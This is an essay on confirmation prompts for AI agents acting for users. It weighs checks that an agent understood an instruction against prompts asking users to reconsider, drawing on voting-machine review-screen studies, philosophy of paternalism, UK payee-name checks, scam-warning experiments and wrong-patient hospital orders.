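The preview also has to match what the agent does. A ballot-marking device, which prints a voter's choices on paper, could show the right names on its screen and print different ones. An agent might accidentally create a similar mismatch if it writes the preview from its general plan instead of the order it is about to send.

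The most demanding check is re-entry, where the user types the name of whatever the agent is about to act on. A person is less likely to type "Northwind" by reflex than to click Yes, and in a hospital trial described later, re-entry prevented more wrong-patient orders than a single click did. But re-entry checks only what the user types, so entering "Northwind" confirms the company but not the account or the amount. Users can also copy the name without thinking if it is on the screen. Mailchimp, an email service, has asked users to type a set word before deleting a mailing list, which slows them down but doesn't check that they have the right list.

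### Confirming the wrong file

A standard joke in software design shows how someone can confirm an action twice without checking it. In the version in Wong's lecture slides, *Human Error*, a user tells the computer to remove a file called "masterpiece". The computer asks if they are sure, and they say yes. It asks "really?", and they say yes again, more firmly. The user realises it was the wrong file only after it is gone.

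Neither question mentions the file. The user knows they want to remove something, so they say yes to both. The second question draws their attention to the same thing as the first, so it doesn't give them another chance to catch the error.

Norman tells a similar story in which the computer does name the file, and the user still confirms. Norman thinks this happens because people tend to focus on the action rather than the object it will affect. Naming the file is therefore not enough if the user can confirm without noticing the name. Norman recommends displaying both the action and the object prominently, and suggests making the object stand out, for example by enlarging it or changing its colour.

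MIT CSAIL's notes use the term "description slip" for applying the right action to the wrong, similar object. An agent that misreads an instruction can make a similar mistake, such as selling the right fund from the wrong account. The confirmation prompt "Sell index fund?" would look fine to the user, while "Sell index fund from your **joint** account?" would give them a chance to notice the error.

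### Voters who approved altered ballots

Experiments with voting machines can give some idea of how often people approve the wrong thing. Many electronic machines show voters a review screen listing their choices before they cast the ballot. Like an agent's preview, the screen shows what the machine has recorded, and only the voter knows whether it is right. Everett (2007), in *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines*, tested whether voters would notice when the screen was wrong.

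In one experiment, people recruited in Houston voted in a mock election with 27 contests. For 53 of them, the review screen left out two or eight of the contests, or added contests they had never seen. Afterwards, 17 of the 53 (32%) said they had noticed. In another experiment, the machine changed one, two or eight of the voter's choices to a different candidate or to no candidate, and 37 of 100 people noticed. People weren't reliably better at noticing eight changes, nearly a third of the ballot, than one.

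When the machine changed people's choices, 95% of participants said they had looked over their ballot somewhat or very carefully. The detection rates may be too high, because the questionnaire told people about the changes before asking if they had noticed. In an earlier experiment with students, Everett found that adding a review screen didn't make voting slower. The later results suggest that many people weren't really using the screen to check their votes. *Now Do Voters Notice Review Screen Anomalies?* (Campbell and Byrne, 2009) also found that voters often missed such changes.

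People did even worse with paper. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation*, researchers set up a realistic polling place in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with machines that printed completed ballots. They used the ballot from the city's recent midterm election and programmed the machines to change one contest on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of participants reviewed the printout at all, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. A few more may have noticed but said nothing, since 7.8% correctly identified the error in a survey afterwards. The University of Michigan (2020) reported that voters missed more than 93% of the errors.

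The difference between the screen and paper results may not be due to the paper. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, questions whether such studies are comparable at all and notes that it is hard to know how much using prototypes affects the results. The researchers also used different measures, counting reports to a poll worker in Ann Arbor and answers to a questionnaire in Houston.

In both places, people did much better when they had a written list of whom to vote for:

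| What the machine altered | Help the voter had | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Contests on the review screen | No list | 12% of 26 |
| Contests on the review screen | Full list | 52% of 27 |
| Choices on the review screen | No list | 18% of 33 |
| Choices on the review screen | List with some contests left blank | 31% of 32 |
| Choices on the review screen | Full list | 60% of 35 |
| One contest on the printed ballot | No help | 7% of 91 |
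| One contest on the printed ballot | List, and a reminder that the paper is the official record | 39% of 13 |
| One contest on the printed ballot | List, and a poll worker asking if they had reviewed it carefully | 86% of 21 |

Voters with a list can check the ballot against it instead of relying on memory. The list was less useful when it included instructions to skip some contests, as many people do in real elections. In that group, 31% noticed, which was not clearly better than the 18% who noticed without a list.

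The Ann Arbor groups that had a list were small, so the gap between 39% and 86% may be partly luck. Still, all 13 people who heard the reminder looked at their ballots and most didn't report the error, so evidently people can look at a ballot without checking it. In Houston, the people who noticed changes had spent longer on the review screen, although Everett couldn't tell whether careful reading led them to the changes or finding a change made them stay longer. An agent should be wary of an approval that comes one second after a long preview appears.

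An agent's users might catch more errors than these voters did. The mock election had little at stake for its participants, and a ballot with 27 contests is longer than many previews. Someone moving £40,000 will probably check more carefully. But users might also catch fewer errors, because the voters had just chosen each candidate themselves, while a user who gives an agent one short instruction may never have thought about many of the details in the preview.

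A check that catches 18% of misreadings, instead of the 90% assumed earlier, still saves an average of £9 on the £500 purchase, so it is worth its £2 cost. But it leaves an expected loss of £41, compared with £5 for the better check, so a designer shouldn't take the user's approval as proof that the agent understood.

Everett warned that official tests of voting machines will overestimate how many people notice changes, because testers usually tell participants whom to vote for. Tests of agent previews have the same problem if participants follow a script that gives the right answer. Real users rarely have such a script, but an agent can show their original instruction next to the preview. This should help when the instruction contains the detail the agent got wrong, such as "£2,000" next to a transfer of £20,000. It won't help much with "my index fund", which could mean either account, so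 the agent should ask which one the user meant.

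## What justifies asking someone to think again

Suppose the user has read the preview of the Northwind trade and confirmed that the agent should sell the fund in both accounts and leave the cash alone. The agent now knows what to do. If it then asks, "This is your deposit money. Do you still want to go ahead?", it needs a different reason from the one it had for asking which account the user meant.

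The argument for this has five steps:

1. The user's wish to be understood justifies an interpretation check.
2. A reconsideration prompt begins where the agent has already understood.
3. So the wish to be understood doesn't justify a reconsideration prompt.
4. Asking someone to think again needs some justification.
5. So a reconsideration prompt needs a justification of its own.

### Testing the steps

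Confirming what the user meant is hard to object to, because users want their instructions followed as they meant them, and a question that prevents a misreading helps with that. A company may have other reasons for the same check, such as preventing complaints, but the user's wish is enough to justify it.

Anyone who gives an instruction wants to be understood, but may not want advice. An agent needs other evidence that the user wants advice, such as an earlier request. A critic could argue that users want to be served well, and that good service includes both confirming what they meant and asking whether they really want it. But people disagree about what good service is. A user who says "sell my index fund" might want a blunt adviser or might only want the sale carried out, and the agent can't tell which from those words.

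Under Step 2, an agent can finish working out what the user meant, although in practice it is rarely certain. It only needs to be certain enough to act, but for a £40,000 trade it needs to be very certain. A harder problem is that the same question can check what the user meant and prompt them to reconsider, as when asking about a possible extra zero also makes them wonder about the sum. The user's wish to be understood justifies asking about the zero only until they answer.

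Step 3 follows from the first two. For example, a waiter who has correctly read back an order for cheesecake can't cite accuracy as a reason to ask whether the customer should eat it.

A designer also can't simply reuse the formula for interpretation checks, which weighs the burden of asking against the loss from acting on a wrong reading. In those checks, a reading is wrong if it differs from what the user meant. A reconsideration prompt concerns a trade the user does intend, so someone must first judge that the trade may be bad for the user before counting its result as a loss. The formula doesn't specify who is entitled to make that judgement.

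Step 4 is the one people are most likely to reject.

### Does a question restrict anyone?

Asking users whether they really want something seems to take nothing away from them, since they can say yes and carry on. The usual definition of paternalism supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because you believe it will do them good. A reconsideration prompt could easily meet the last two conditions, but it's less obvious that it interferes with anything. According to the same entry, philosophers normally contrast paternalism with giving people information or good arguments. John Stuart Mill likewise accepted reasoning with someone, persuading them and even entreating them for their own good, but not compelling them.

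But when an agent asks whether you're sure, it usually holds your order for shares until you reply, and if you are on a flight while the price moves, you lose the trade you wanted. A friend who asks the same question doesn't stop you from buying. George Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* gives several everyday examples of paternalism. In one, someone ignores a sibling's request to stop by the liquor store because they don't want the sibling to come to depend on alcohol. The sibling can still go alone, just as the Northwind user can still place the order by hand, but both were relying on help that somebody withheld for their own good.

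An agent could ask and carry on without waiting, but if the action is hard to undo, the answer would often come too late to be useful. So in the cases where reconsideration matters most, asking also means waiting for the answer.

Asking someone to think again needs a reason even when it isn't paternalistic, though the objection also assumes otherwise. The question takes up attention and may put them off a choice that was good for them. When these drawbacks are small, a small reason is enough to outweigh them.

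### Can giving reasons be paternalistic?

Tsai goes further in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), arguing that you can treat someone paternalistically even when all you do is offer them good reasons. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out the three conditions that Tsai considers jointly sufficient:

- The persuader acts out of distrust in the other person's ability to gather and weigh the evidence in a way that serves their own good.
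- The persuader conveys this distrust, directly or indirectly.
- The persuasion intrudes on the person's deliberation, so that they can't engage with the reasons independently.

Tsai's main example is a father, Peter, whose daughter Claire has offers from law schools and from philosophy PhD programmes. Peter doubts that she will consider everything she should, and he thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake. She has another month to decide, but that same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, job prospects and testimonials about the climate for women in both professions. He makes clear that he wants her to choose law, and nothing she could say would change his mind. Everything he tells her may be true and relevant, but Tsai objects that he intervenes before Claire has had the chance to work through the decision herself, so whatever she chooses will be less fully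 her own.

Galley replies that each condition is a matter of degree. All persuasion involves some distrust, because you wouldn't offer someone a reason if you were sure they had already taken it into account. Everybody has limited time and attention, so it's no insult to think Claire might have missed one article or statistic. Peter could also have hedged, acknowledged that the decision was hers, and listened to her reasons for preferring philosophy. Galley thinks Peter's certainty and closed mind account for much of what seems wrong in the example, and both are separate from giving reasons.

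In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) similarly argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, the example counts only against bad persuasion. Bondy also argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry for the sake of what they will come to know or believe. On that view, the Northwind user's complaint would be that the agent meddled with how they were making up their mind, even if it never obstructed the trade.

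Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains why giving someone reasons usually avoids the charge of paternalism. For Cholbi, paternalism is wrong because one person substitutes their own judgement for another's. Openly offering reasons is close to the opposite, because it gives the other person a chance to show that they can judge for themselves. But Cholbi says only that this "typically" deflects the charge, and accepts Tsai's point about timing and tone. If you flood someone with relevant considerations while pressing them to decide quickly, you can give only good reasons and still leave them little room to think.

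Cholbi's defence depends on offering a reason, and a bare "Are you sure?" doesn't include one. The user has to guess what the agent has in mind. "This is your deposit money" is easier to defend because the user can consider the reason and reject it.

Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that offering someone reasons can be objectionable, but disagrees about why. Harter thinks it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. On this view, if two users received the same prompt about the same trade, only the one who had said "just place the order, please" would have grounds to object.

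Software perhaps can't distrust anyone, but its designers can, and a prompt may reflect their view that users aren't fit to make a certain kind of decision. Cholbi compares paternalism with cruelty, which we define by the attitudes behind it, though people can also be cruel by accident. A designer could therefore build a condescending prompt without meaning to.

### Asking once and asking again

Tsai's argument has little force against a single short question. An agent that says "This is your deposit money. Do you still want to go ahead?" suggests only that the user might have overlooked something, as anyone might. The question takes a few seconds and offers only one reason, and the agent will accept the answer. Tsai's conditions are barely met, if at all. The agent therefore needs little justification for asking, but it still needs some reason to think that this user, or users making this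 kind of choice, may want to be asked.

Suppose the user replies, "Yes, I know it's the deposit", and the agent asks, "Are you really sure you want to risk it?" The user has already shown that they know the relevant fact, so the second question can't be meant to inform them. It implies that their first answer didn't count. If the agent keeps asking until the user says no, it has started to resemble Peter, who wanted one particular outcome and wasn't open to Claire's reasons. The agent now plainly distrusts the user, who has to defend a decision instead of making one. The part of Tsai's argument that survives the replies is a fairly strong objection to this sort of repetition.

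An agent can ask again if the risk has changed since the user answered. For example, if the user approves a Northwind trade and the company's auditor then resigns, the user hasn't yet considered the new risk. But even asking only once per trade may feel like nagging if the user makes twenty trades.

Staying silent can also be disrespectful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference. Cholbi also considers it paternalistic to keep information from someone for their own benefit. Galley argues that it can be paternalistic to give up on persuading people about moral questions because you distrust their ability to respond to reasons. An agent that knew about the auditor and kept quiet because the user might panic would be open to the same criticism as one that nagged.

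### Closing a gambling account

Even one polite question, such as "Are you sure?", can work against a user whose decision was a way of protecting themselves. For example, someone who has decided to stop betting might tell an agent to close their online betting account because they expect to want to bet again when there is a match on Saturday.

The philosopher Richard Holton calls a decision like this a **resolution**. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defines resolutions as intentions that serve partly to defeat the contrary desires a person expects to have. Holton's examples include giving up smoking and meat. If you drop a resolution because of the very desire you formed it to resist, people can accuse you of weakness of will, whereas you are at worst fickle if a new desire makes you switch restaurants.

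Holton, citing the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that intentions generally save us from deliberating again. A resolution does this when deliberating is risky, because temptation can change a person's judgement as well as their desires. On Saturday the gambler may sincerely think that one small bet would be fine. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) attributes to Holton a fuller account in which a resolution is a pair of intentions, one to do the thing and a second, about the first, to block a shift in judgement. Asking "Are you sure?" invites the person to set that second intention aside.

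Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, states two rules that help explain why merely reconsidering can matter so much. Under the stricter rule, you should not form an intention if you believe that, were you to reconsider it when the time came, you ought to change your mind. Under the looser rule, you should not form an intention if you believe that you ought to reconsider it *and* change your mind. Suppose the gambler knows that a single bet will look harmless on Saturday, and that anyone weighing it up at that moment would reasonably place it. The stricter rule then forbids the resolution to stop. The looser rule allows it, provided the gambler has no good reason to reopen the question on Saturday. So if the looser rule is right, a prompt to think again can undo a sensible resolution, because the person needed to avoid reconsidering it.

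Reopening the question can also be tiring. Holton points to evidence that people controlling their emotions, attention or thoughts show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. The gambler may already have made that effort to reach the closing screen, and the prompt requires it again.

*Reconsidering Resolutions* raises an objection to Holton's account. If temptation can overturn the intention to stop, it can just as easily overturn the intention to stand by that intention. This casts doubt on how much a resolution protects a decision. Even so, a prompt to reconsider isn't neutral, because a small push is enough to overturn a weakly protected decision.

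Holton doesn't think people should keep every resolution. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one day would be stubborn to carry on. The gambler, too, could have a good reason to think again, but the agent has no sign of such a reason, and asking "Are you sure?" doesn't provide one. The agent could still check its interpretation by asking, "The sports account or the poker account?", or mention that the account holds £60 that the user will need to withdraw, since neither invites the user to go back to betting.

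The argument shows that a prompt isn't neutral merely because it leaves both options available, though it would take an experiment to show how many people would keep the account open because of the question. The same three words before a £500 bet would help a person who had resolved to stop. A prompt can support or undermine someone's considered judgement, depending on the person and the moment, so the agent needs a reason for asking this person now. The three main candidates are doubt about whether the choice is informed and voluntary, the user's own earlier wishes, and the user's welfare as the agent judges it.

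### Doubt that the choice is informed and voluntary

The best-known defence of stepping in on this ground comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that a public officer or anyone else may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

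Mill then considers a case where harm is possible but not certain. He argues that only the man himself can judge whether his motive for crossing the bridge justifies the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect fully.

The Northwind trade risks harm but isn't certain to cause it, and there is time to talk, so Mill's rule supports only a warning. Deleting the only copy of some family photographs would make the loss certain, but an agent can still warn the user first. There would be a better case for stopping someone without a warning if a payment were due to leave at midnight, the user were asleep, and the agent got proof at 11:58 that the receiving account belonged to a thief. The agent could hold the payment because the user wants to pay a supplier, not a thief.

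Mill's reasoning leads to **soft paternalism**, which permits interference for a person's own good only when their choice may not be informed and voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a variation on the bridge example, in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him go.

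The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the position its name. The encyclopedia describes his version as allowing others to step in when people aren't acting fully voluntarily, to give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning. If the person then makes a voluntary choice, others must respect it. Intoxication, ignorance and serious psychological disorders are the standard examples of what makes a choice less voluntary. Tsai notes that Feinberg would add powerful passions such as rage, and gripping moods such as depression or mania.

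An agent that pauses briefly to ask a question is doing a mild version of taking the man's arm while somebody finds an interpreter. The agent is trying to find something out, and it can stop once it has. Because the pause is mild and limited, the need to find out is the most secure ground for a reconsideration prompt, and even someone who strongly opposes paternalism could accept it.

Doubt about whether a user is informed doesn't justify every prompt to think again. The encyclopedia separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. You may restrain someone who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground. If he jumps because he thinks it's important to be spontaneous, you object to his values, and only a "strong" paternalist would restrain him for that. A Northwind user who believes the company is a broad fund is mistaken about the facts. One who would rather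 gamble on getting rich than buy a house has different priorities from most people, and doubt about whether they are informed gives the agent no reason to challenge those priorities.

Without a further requirement, this ground would let an agent question every order, because nobody is ever fully informed and most purchases involve some excitement. The agent should therefore need a specific sign that something is wrong. "Put it all in Northwind, I want it somewhere safe" is one, because a single company's shares are not a safe place for a deposit. The size of the trade isn't much of a sign by itself, since people knowingly take large risks. But a weaker sign should be enough when more is at stake, because missing a misunderstanding about a house deposit does more damage than missing one about a pair of shoes.

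Emotional states are harder for an agent to detect and deal with than ignorance. An agent might suspect that a user who types in capitals at three in the morning after a run of losses is worked up, but some people just type that way and work nights. Asking is also a poor test, because someone too worked up to reflect will probably say yes without reflecting. The agent has a better reason to ask when the user lacks a relevant fact, provided it supplies that fact. If the user then says yes, the agent need not ask again.

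### What the user asked for earlier

If a user tells an agent, "If I ever try to spend the house deposit, ask me about it first," the agent is following an instruction when it later asks. Cholbi argues that acting with someone's consent isn't paternalistic, because their own judgement authorises what happens to them. This can hold even when force is used. In Ulysses contracts, for example, some psychiatric patients agree in advance to treatment during periods when they won't be competent to consent.

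Consent can also remove the disrespect in an act, while a good outcome can only outweigh it. Marshall draws this distinction in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*. If you give fully informed, rational consent to somebody's attempt to persuade you, you have little or nothing to resent. If they lie to you and it turns out well, the good result may justify the lie, but they might still owe you an apology. Marshall is writing about politics, but the distinction also applies to confirmation prompts. A user who asked for the prompt has no complaint about disrespect, while one who didn't might have a complaint even if it saved their deposit.

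The actual Northwind user only mentioned once that the fund was for a house deposit next spring, and didn't ask the agent to hold them to that plan. In Holton's terms, the plan probably wasn't even a resolution, because nothing suggests that the user expected to be tempted by Northwind and wanted to resist. Dropping an ordinary plan is at most fickle, and people are entitled to do that with their own money.

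Even a real resolution raises the question of why the earlier self should have any say. The person giving the instruction today may know more than they did last year, and today's preferences are the ones they actually have. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe a puzzle in which an act can seem rational given someone's present beliefs and desires, yet irrational given their resolution. They say this threatens the force of resolutions in general, since temptation often shifts both desire and judgement. Their title, *Resolutions provide reasons*, indicates their answer. *Resolution and Resolve* describes a woman called Ann whose preferences have changed, and says the current philosophical literature on resolutions is mainly concerned with whether she can rationally act on her earlier ones.

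One argument for the earlier self treats the conflict like a disagreement between two people. If someone as well informed as you reaches the opposite conclusion, that is some reason to doubt your own. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) sketches such an argument, in which the resolute self's disagreement may undermine the judgement a person makes when their resolve has failed. For an agent, this seems most persuasive when the earlier self thought about exactly this situation in a calmer moment, and weaker when the later self has learned something new. Holton also holds that you can revise a resolution without being weak-willed if you become convinced it rested on a false premise, unless that conviction only rationalises the desire you were resisting.

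An agent that only asks a question doesn't have to decide whether the user's earlier or present wish is right. It can remind the user what they said earlier and let them decide. It is much harder for the agent if the user asked it to block the trade and now says, "Forget that, I've changed my mind." The agent then has to choose between two instructions from the same competent adult. The example of Ulysses doesn't settle which to follow, because Ulysses and the psychiatric patients expected to be out of their right minds.

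The main danger in relying on earlier wishes is that people express so many that an agent with a long memory could find one that conflicts with almost any instruction. The user may once have wanted to save more, eat less sugar or spend less time online. An earlier request or goal should justify asking again only if it is specific enough to cover the present choice and the agent has no evidence that the user has since dropped it. If the user clearly asked to be questioned, the agent is justified in doing so in the way they requested. A stated goal like the house deposit justifies less, perhaps one reminder when the conflict is obvious and a lot is at stake.

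### The user's welfare as the agent judges it

Suppose the user knows the risk, is calm, and never asked anyone to look after the deposit. The agent has analysed Northwind's accounts and expects the shares to fall by half. If it asks the user to reconsider only because it thinks the trade is bad for them, it relies on **hard paternalism**, the view that interference for a person's own good can be justified even when their choice is informed and voluntary. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop the man at the bridge even if he knew it was unsafe. Asking the user to reconsider is far milder than stopping them, but the agent would be doing it for the same reason, the person's own good.

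Asking the question takes a few seconds and could protect years of savings, so on a simple count of benefits and harms the agent should ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other arguments for a similar conclusion. The first is that restricting someone now may protect their autonomy later, which is roughly why Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery. The second is that people might all agree to certain kinds of interference if they thought about it with suitable knowledge and motives. For example, knowing that we tend to undervalue the future, we might agree to a law requiring seat belts. Many people would probably agree to be asked one question before they spent a house deposit. That makes the prompt easier to defend, but this defense relies on what users would want, which brings it closer to the case of the user who did ask for the prompt.

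Relying on the agent's judgement alone is risky because it may know a lot about Northwind but very little about what the deposit is worth to this user. The user may no longer want to live with the partner they were saving with, or may prefer a small chance of leaving their job to a near-certainty of owning a flat. Mill says that a person's way of laying out their life is best "because it is his own mode", which implies that a better-informed adviser could still make it worse by taking over. The encyclopedia adds that if nobody can reliably tell when paternalism helps and when it harms, even someone who cares only about consequences has reason to rule it out.

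The justification also depends on who is asking. Tsai argues that a close relationship can strengthen the case for paternalism, because friends and partners have a shared history, understand each other, take part in each other's projects, and are vulnerable to each other. An agent that has worked for someone for years may have some of that understanding, but it has little of the rest, and it wouldn't share the consequences if the user lost a deposit and had to live somewhere smaller.

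An agent's prompt can also resemble a general policy more than advice from a friend. Tsai observes that an official saying Americans need to save more is different from your in-law saying that you do. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, similarly argues that state paternalism has an advantage over paternalism between individuals because the state is more distant from the citizen. A prompt shown before every trade above £10,000 therefore implies no judgement of the individual user, unlike one shown because the agent has judged that user to be rash. The general prompt is less insulting, but it interrupts many more people who don't need it.

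The justification an agent needs also depends on what it is trying to influence. Cholbi gives the example of a recovered alcoholic who wants to stop her adult son from drinking. If he has already decided not to drink, she might hide the fact that a heavy-drinking friend has called to invite him out. If he hasn't decided, she might exaggerate the dangers of alcohol. She would be deceiving him either way, but Cholbi thinks the exaggeration is worse because it tampers with which goals he adopts, not just how well he pursues them. An honest prompt is much less serious than either deception, but the same distinction applies. An agent that says "This is your deposit money" to a user who wants a house is helping them pursue their own goal. It needs far more justification to say "You'd be better off with a house than a gamble", because it is then trying to choose the goal for them.

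Another drawback of asking because of a welfare judgement is that the user's answer doesn't remove the reason for asking. If the agent asks because the user may not know about a risk, it can stop when the user shows that they know. If it asks because the user requested a reminder, it can stop once it has given one. But a trade that looked harmful before the user said yes will look just as harmful afterwards, so the agent has the same reason to ask again, and only respect for the user's decision will stop it.

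## Payments, medical orders and contract law, where the two are kept apart

Bank customers can lose money by sending it to the wrong account, or by sending it to the account they meant because a fraudster has lied to them. UK banks use a name check against the first problem and scam warnings against the second. Hospitals and contract law also separate unintended actions from intended ones that may be unwise.

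### Checking the name on the account

A UK bank transfer goes to a sort code and an account number, so one mistyped digit can send the rent to a stranger. Under Confirmation of Payee, which UK banks began using in 2020, the payer also enters a name, and the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether that name belongs to the account. The payer learns that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that the banks couldn't run the check. The payer can usually go ahead whatever the result.

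Payment providers in the eurozone have had to run a similar check, called Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025 (Kirchmann, *Verification of Payee*). The check is free to payers for both standard and instant transfers, according to Finextra's *Europe’s Instant Payments Regulation and the 9 October deadline, explained*.

Both are interpretation checks, because they help establish where the payer means the money to go. Their advantage over a preview is that they don't rely on people to spot the error themselves, which most of the voters with altered ballots failed to do. The payer identifies the destination twice, by name and by number, and the banks compare the two. If a digit is wrong, the name and number usually won't match, even if the payer isn't concentrating. An agent could use the same method whenever a user gives a name and an account number, or a date and a day of the week.

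The name check can also catch some mistakes, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) lists four that it can prevent. In three of them the payer enters a wrong number, and in the fourth the payee supplies the wrong details. In that last case the payer types what they intended, so reading the number back wouldn't help. The name check works because it tells the payer that the account belongs to someone else, which they didn't know, so it is partly a disclosure.

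UK providers now run over 2 million of these checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026). The regulator also cites a 59% fall in claims for payments to the wrong account since the launch, based on figures from Pay.UK, the company that runs the service. *Shaping payments in Australia* explains that the fall is in claims as a share of all transfers over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, so growth in the number of transfers doesn't distort it.

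There was no control group, so the 59% may partly reflect other changes. But the timing in the regulator's 2021 analysis, which used quarterly data from the six largest banking groups, is consistent with the check having an effect. Wrong-account payments began to fall in early 2020, when the first banks introduced the check, fell further as more banks joined, and levelled off at the end of the year. The pandemic was also changing how people paid then, but it is hard to see why that would have made them type account numbers more accurately.

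Some payments still go astray. In 2021 the banks couldn't run the check in around 10–15% of cases, and some customers paid despite a mismatch. In a YouGov survey of just over 2,000 people for Lloyds Bank, 8% admitted to ignoring a mismatch and paying without checking further (Finextra, *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*). Some of them may have had a good reason, such as knowing that a builder trades under a different name. Out-of-date names can also cause problems, and *Payments* (2025), from Luxembourg's bankers' association (ABBL), advises customers to update their lists of saved payees.

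### Warning people who intend to pay

In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster persuades someone to send the money themselves. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines these scams as ones where either the recipient isn't who the payer intended or the payment isn't for the purpose the payer intended.

The name check can help with the first branch. Suppose a fraudster intercepts a builder's invoice and changes the bank details. When the customer enters the builder's name, the bank reports a mismatch because the account belongs to someone else. On the second branch, a buyer might pay an online seller for a laptop that doesn't exist. The seller's name matches the account, so the bank reports no mismatch. The buyer means to pay that seller, but only because they falsely believe the laptop exists.

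Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written for the regulator, recommends prompting people to consider whether an offer is "too good to be true". Even a soft paternalist could support this reconsideration prompt, since the buyer's choice isn't an informed one. The bank usually can't just tell the buyer that the laptop doesn't exist, because it knows only that the payment looks like others that turned out to be scams.

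Fraudsters can also prepare their victims for a warning. In 2020, wrong-account payments were falling, but the types of scam that the name check should prevent were rising at the same banks. The Payment Systems Regulator thinks they would have risen more without the check, because fraud was growing generally and scams were shifting towards providers that didn't yet offer it. But the banks also reported that fraudsters coached people to ignore a mismatch, for example by saying that a "safe account" was too new to show up. Someone who has mistyped a digit hasn't been given such a reason to ignore the warning. Other fraudsters sent their victims to accounts where the name did match.

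By 2026 Pay.UK was reporting that losses from some types of fraud had fallen by 20–40% since the launch, so the check probably helps against scams. How much of the fall it caused is unclear.

The best experiment on the warnings themselves used a mock banking app. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, gave UK adults three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace, and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned more if they paid the genuine requests and refused the fraudulent one. Nearly 9,000 people completed all three tasks, each randomly assigned to one of eight versions of the app.

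The control version had the kind of warnings banks normally show. Some versions added messages about how much money the user could lose. Others added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. In half the versions, the app showed warnings mainly when a payment looked risky. The table gives approximate results for four of the eight versions.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudulent request | Share of genuine requests paid |
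|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings, plus buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings aimed at risky payments | No clear change | 65% |
| Warnings aimed at risky payments, plus buttons | 4% | 50% |

Messages about losing money cut fraudulent payments by only 18%, or about 4 percentage points, and made no clear difference when the fraud came third. The buttons reduced these payments much more, and their effect lasted. Among people who had both the buttons and the targeted warnings, 1% paid when the fraud came third, compared with 18% in the control group. Perhaps many participants already had doubts but lacked an easy way to stop.

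The buttons also put people off genuine payments, which matters more outside the experiment, where scams are rare. Suppose a bank adds the buttons to 100,000 payment requests, of which 100 are scams. If people behaved as they did in the mock app, the buttons would stop 12 scams and about 14,000 genuine payments. Fewer genuine payments would be stopped in practice, because the participants knew that some requests might be fraudulent and were probably more suspicious than usual. Real customers might also return to a payment they had saved for later. Still, a bank has good reason to target its warnings, and an agent shouldn't question every purchase just because a few are unwise.

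The participants also had no fraudster on the phone telling them what to click, so warnings may work less well in practice. According to Axiom Economics, there is relatively little research on whether these interventions work in real-world settings. After UK banks had to start reimbursing most scam victims in October 2024, losses fell by £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics. But the banks had also improved their monitoring, held more suspicious payments and trained staff to talk customers out of scams, so it is unclear how much the warnings contributed.

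### The wrong patient and the wrong drug

A doctor can order the right drug for the wrong patient by working in the wrong electronic record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a case in which someone ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking "MC Jane Doe" (Jane Doe's male child) for his mother. Clinicians choose the wrong patient for fewer than one in 1,000 orders, but they place so many that this could still mean about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States, according to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*.

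In *Understanding and Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* (2013), Adelman and colleagues tested two ways of preventing wrong-patient orders by randomly assigning 4,028 clinicians to three groups. One group saw an alert with the patient's identity and confirmed it with a click. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before placing an order. The control group had no extra step.

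The researchers couldn't ask about every order, so they counted how often a clinician cancelled an order soon after placing it and then placed the same order for another patient. They had earlier checked 223 of these events and found that 170 were real wrong-patient orders. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) reviewed 15 papers in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* and found this to be one of the main automated methods. This method misses errors the clinician never notices, which may be the most dangerous kind.

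Across about 900,000 ordering sessions, the alert reduced the odds of such an event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The alert's benefit may therefore be very small. Re-entry probably works better for the same reason that the name check works for payments. The clinician has to describe the patient they have in mind, and the computer compares that description with the open record.

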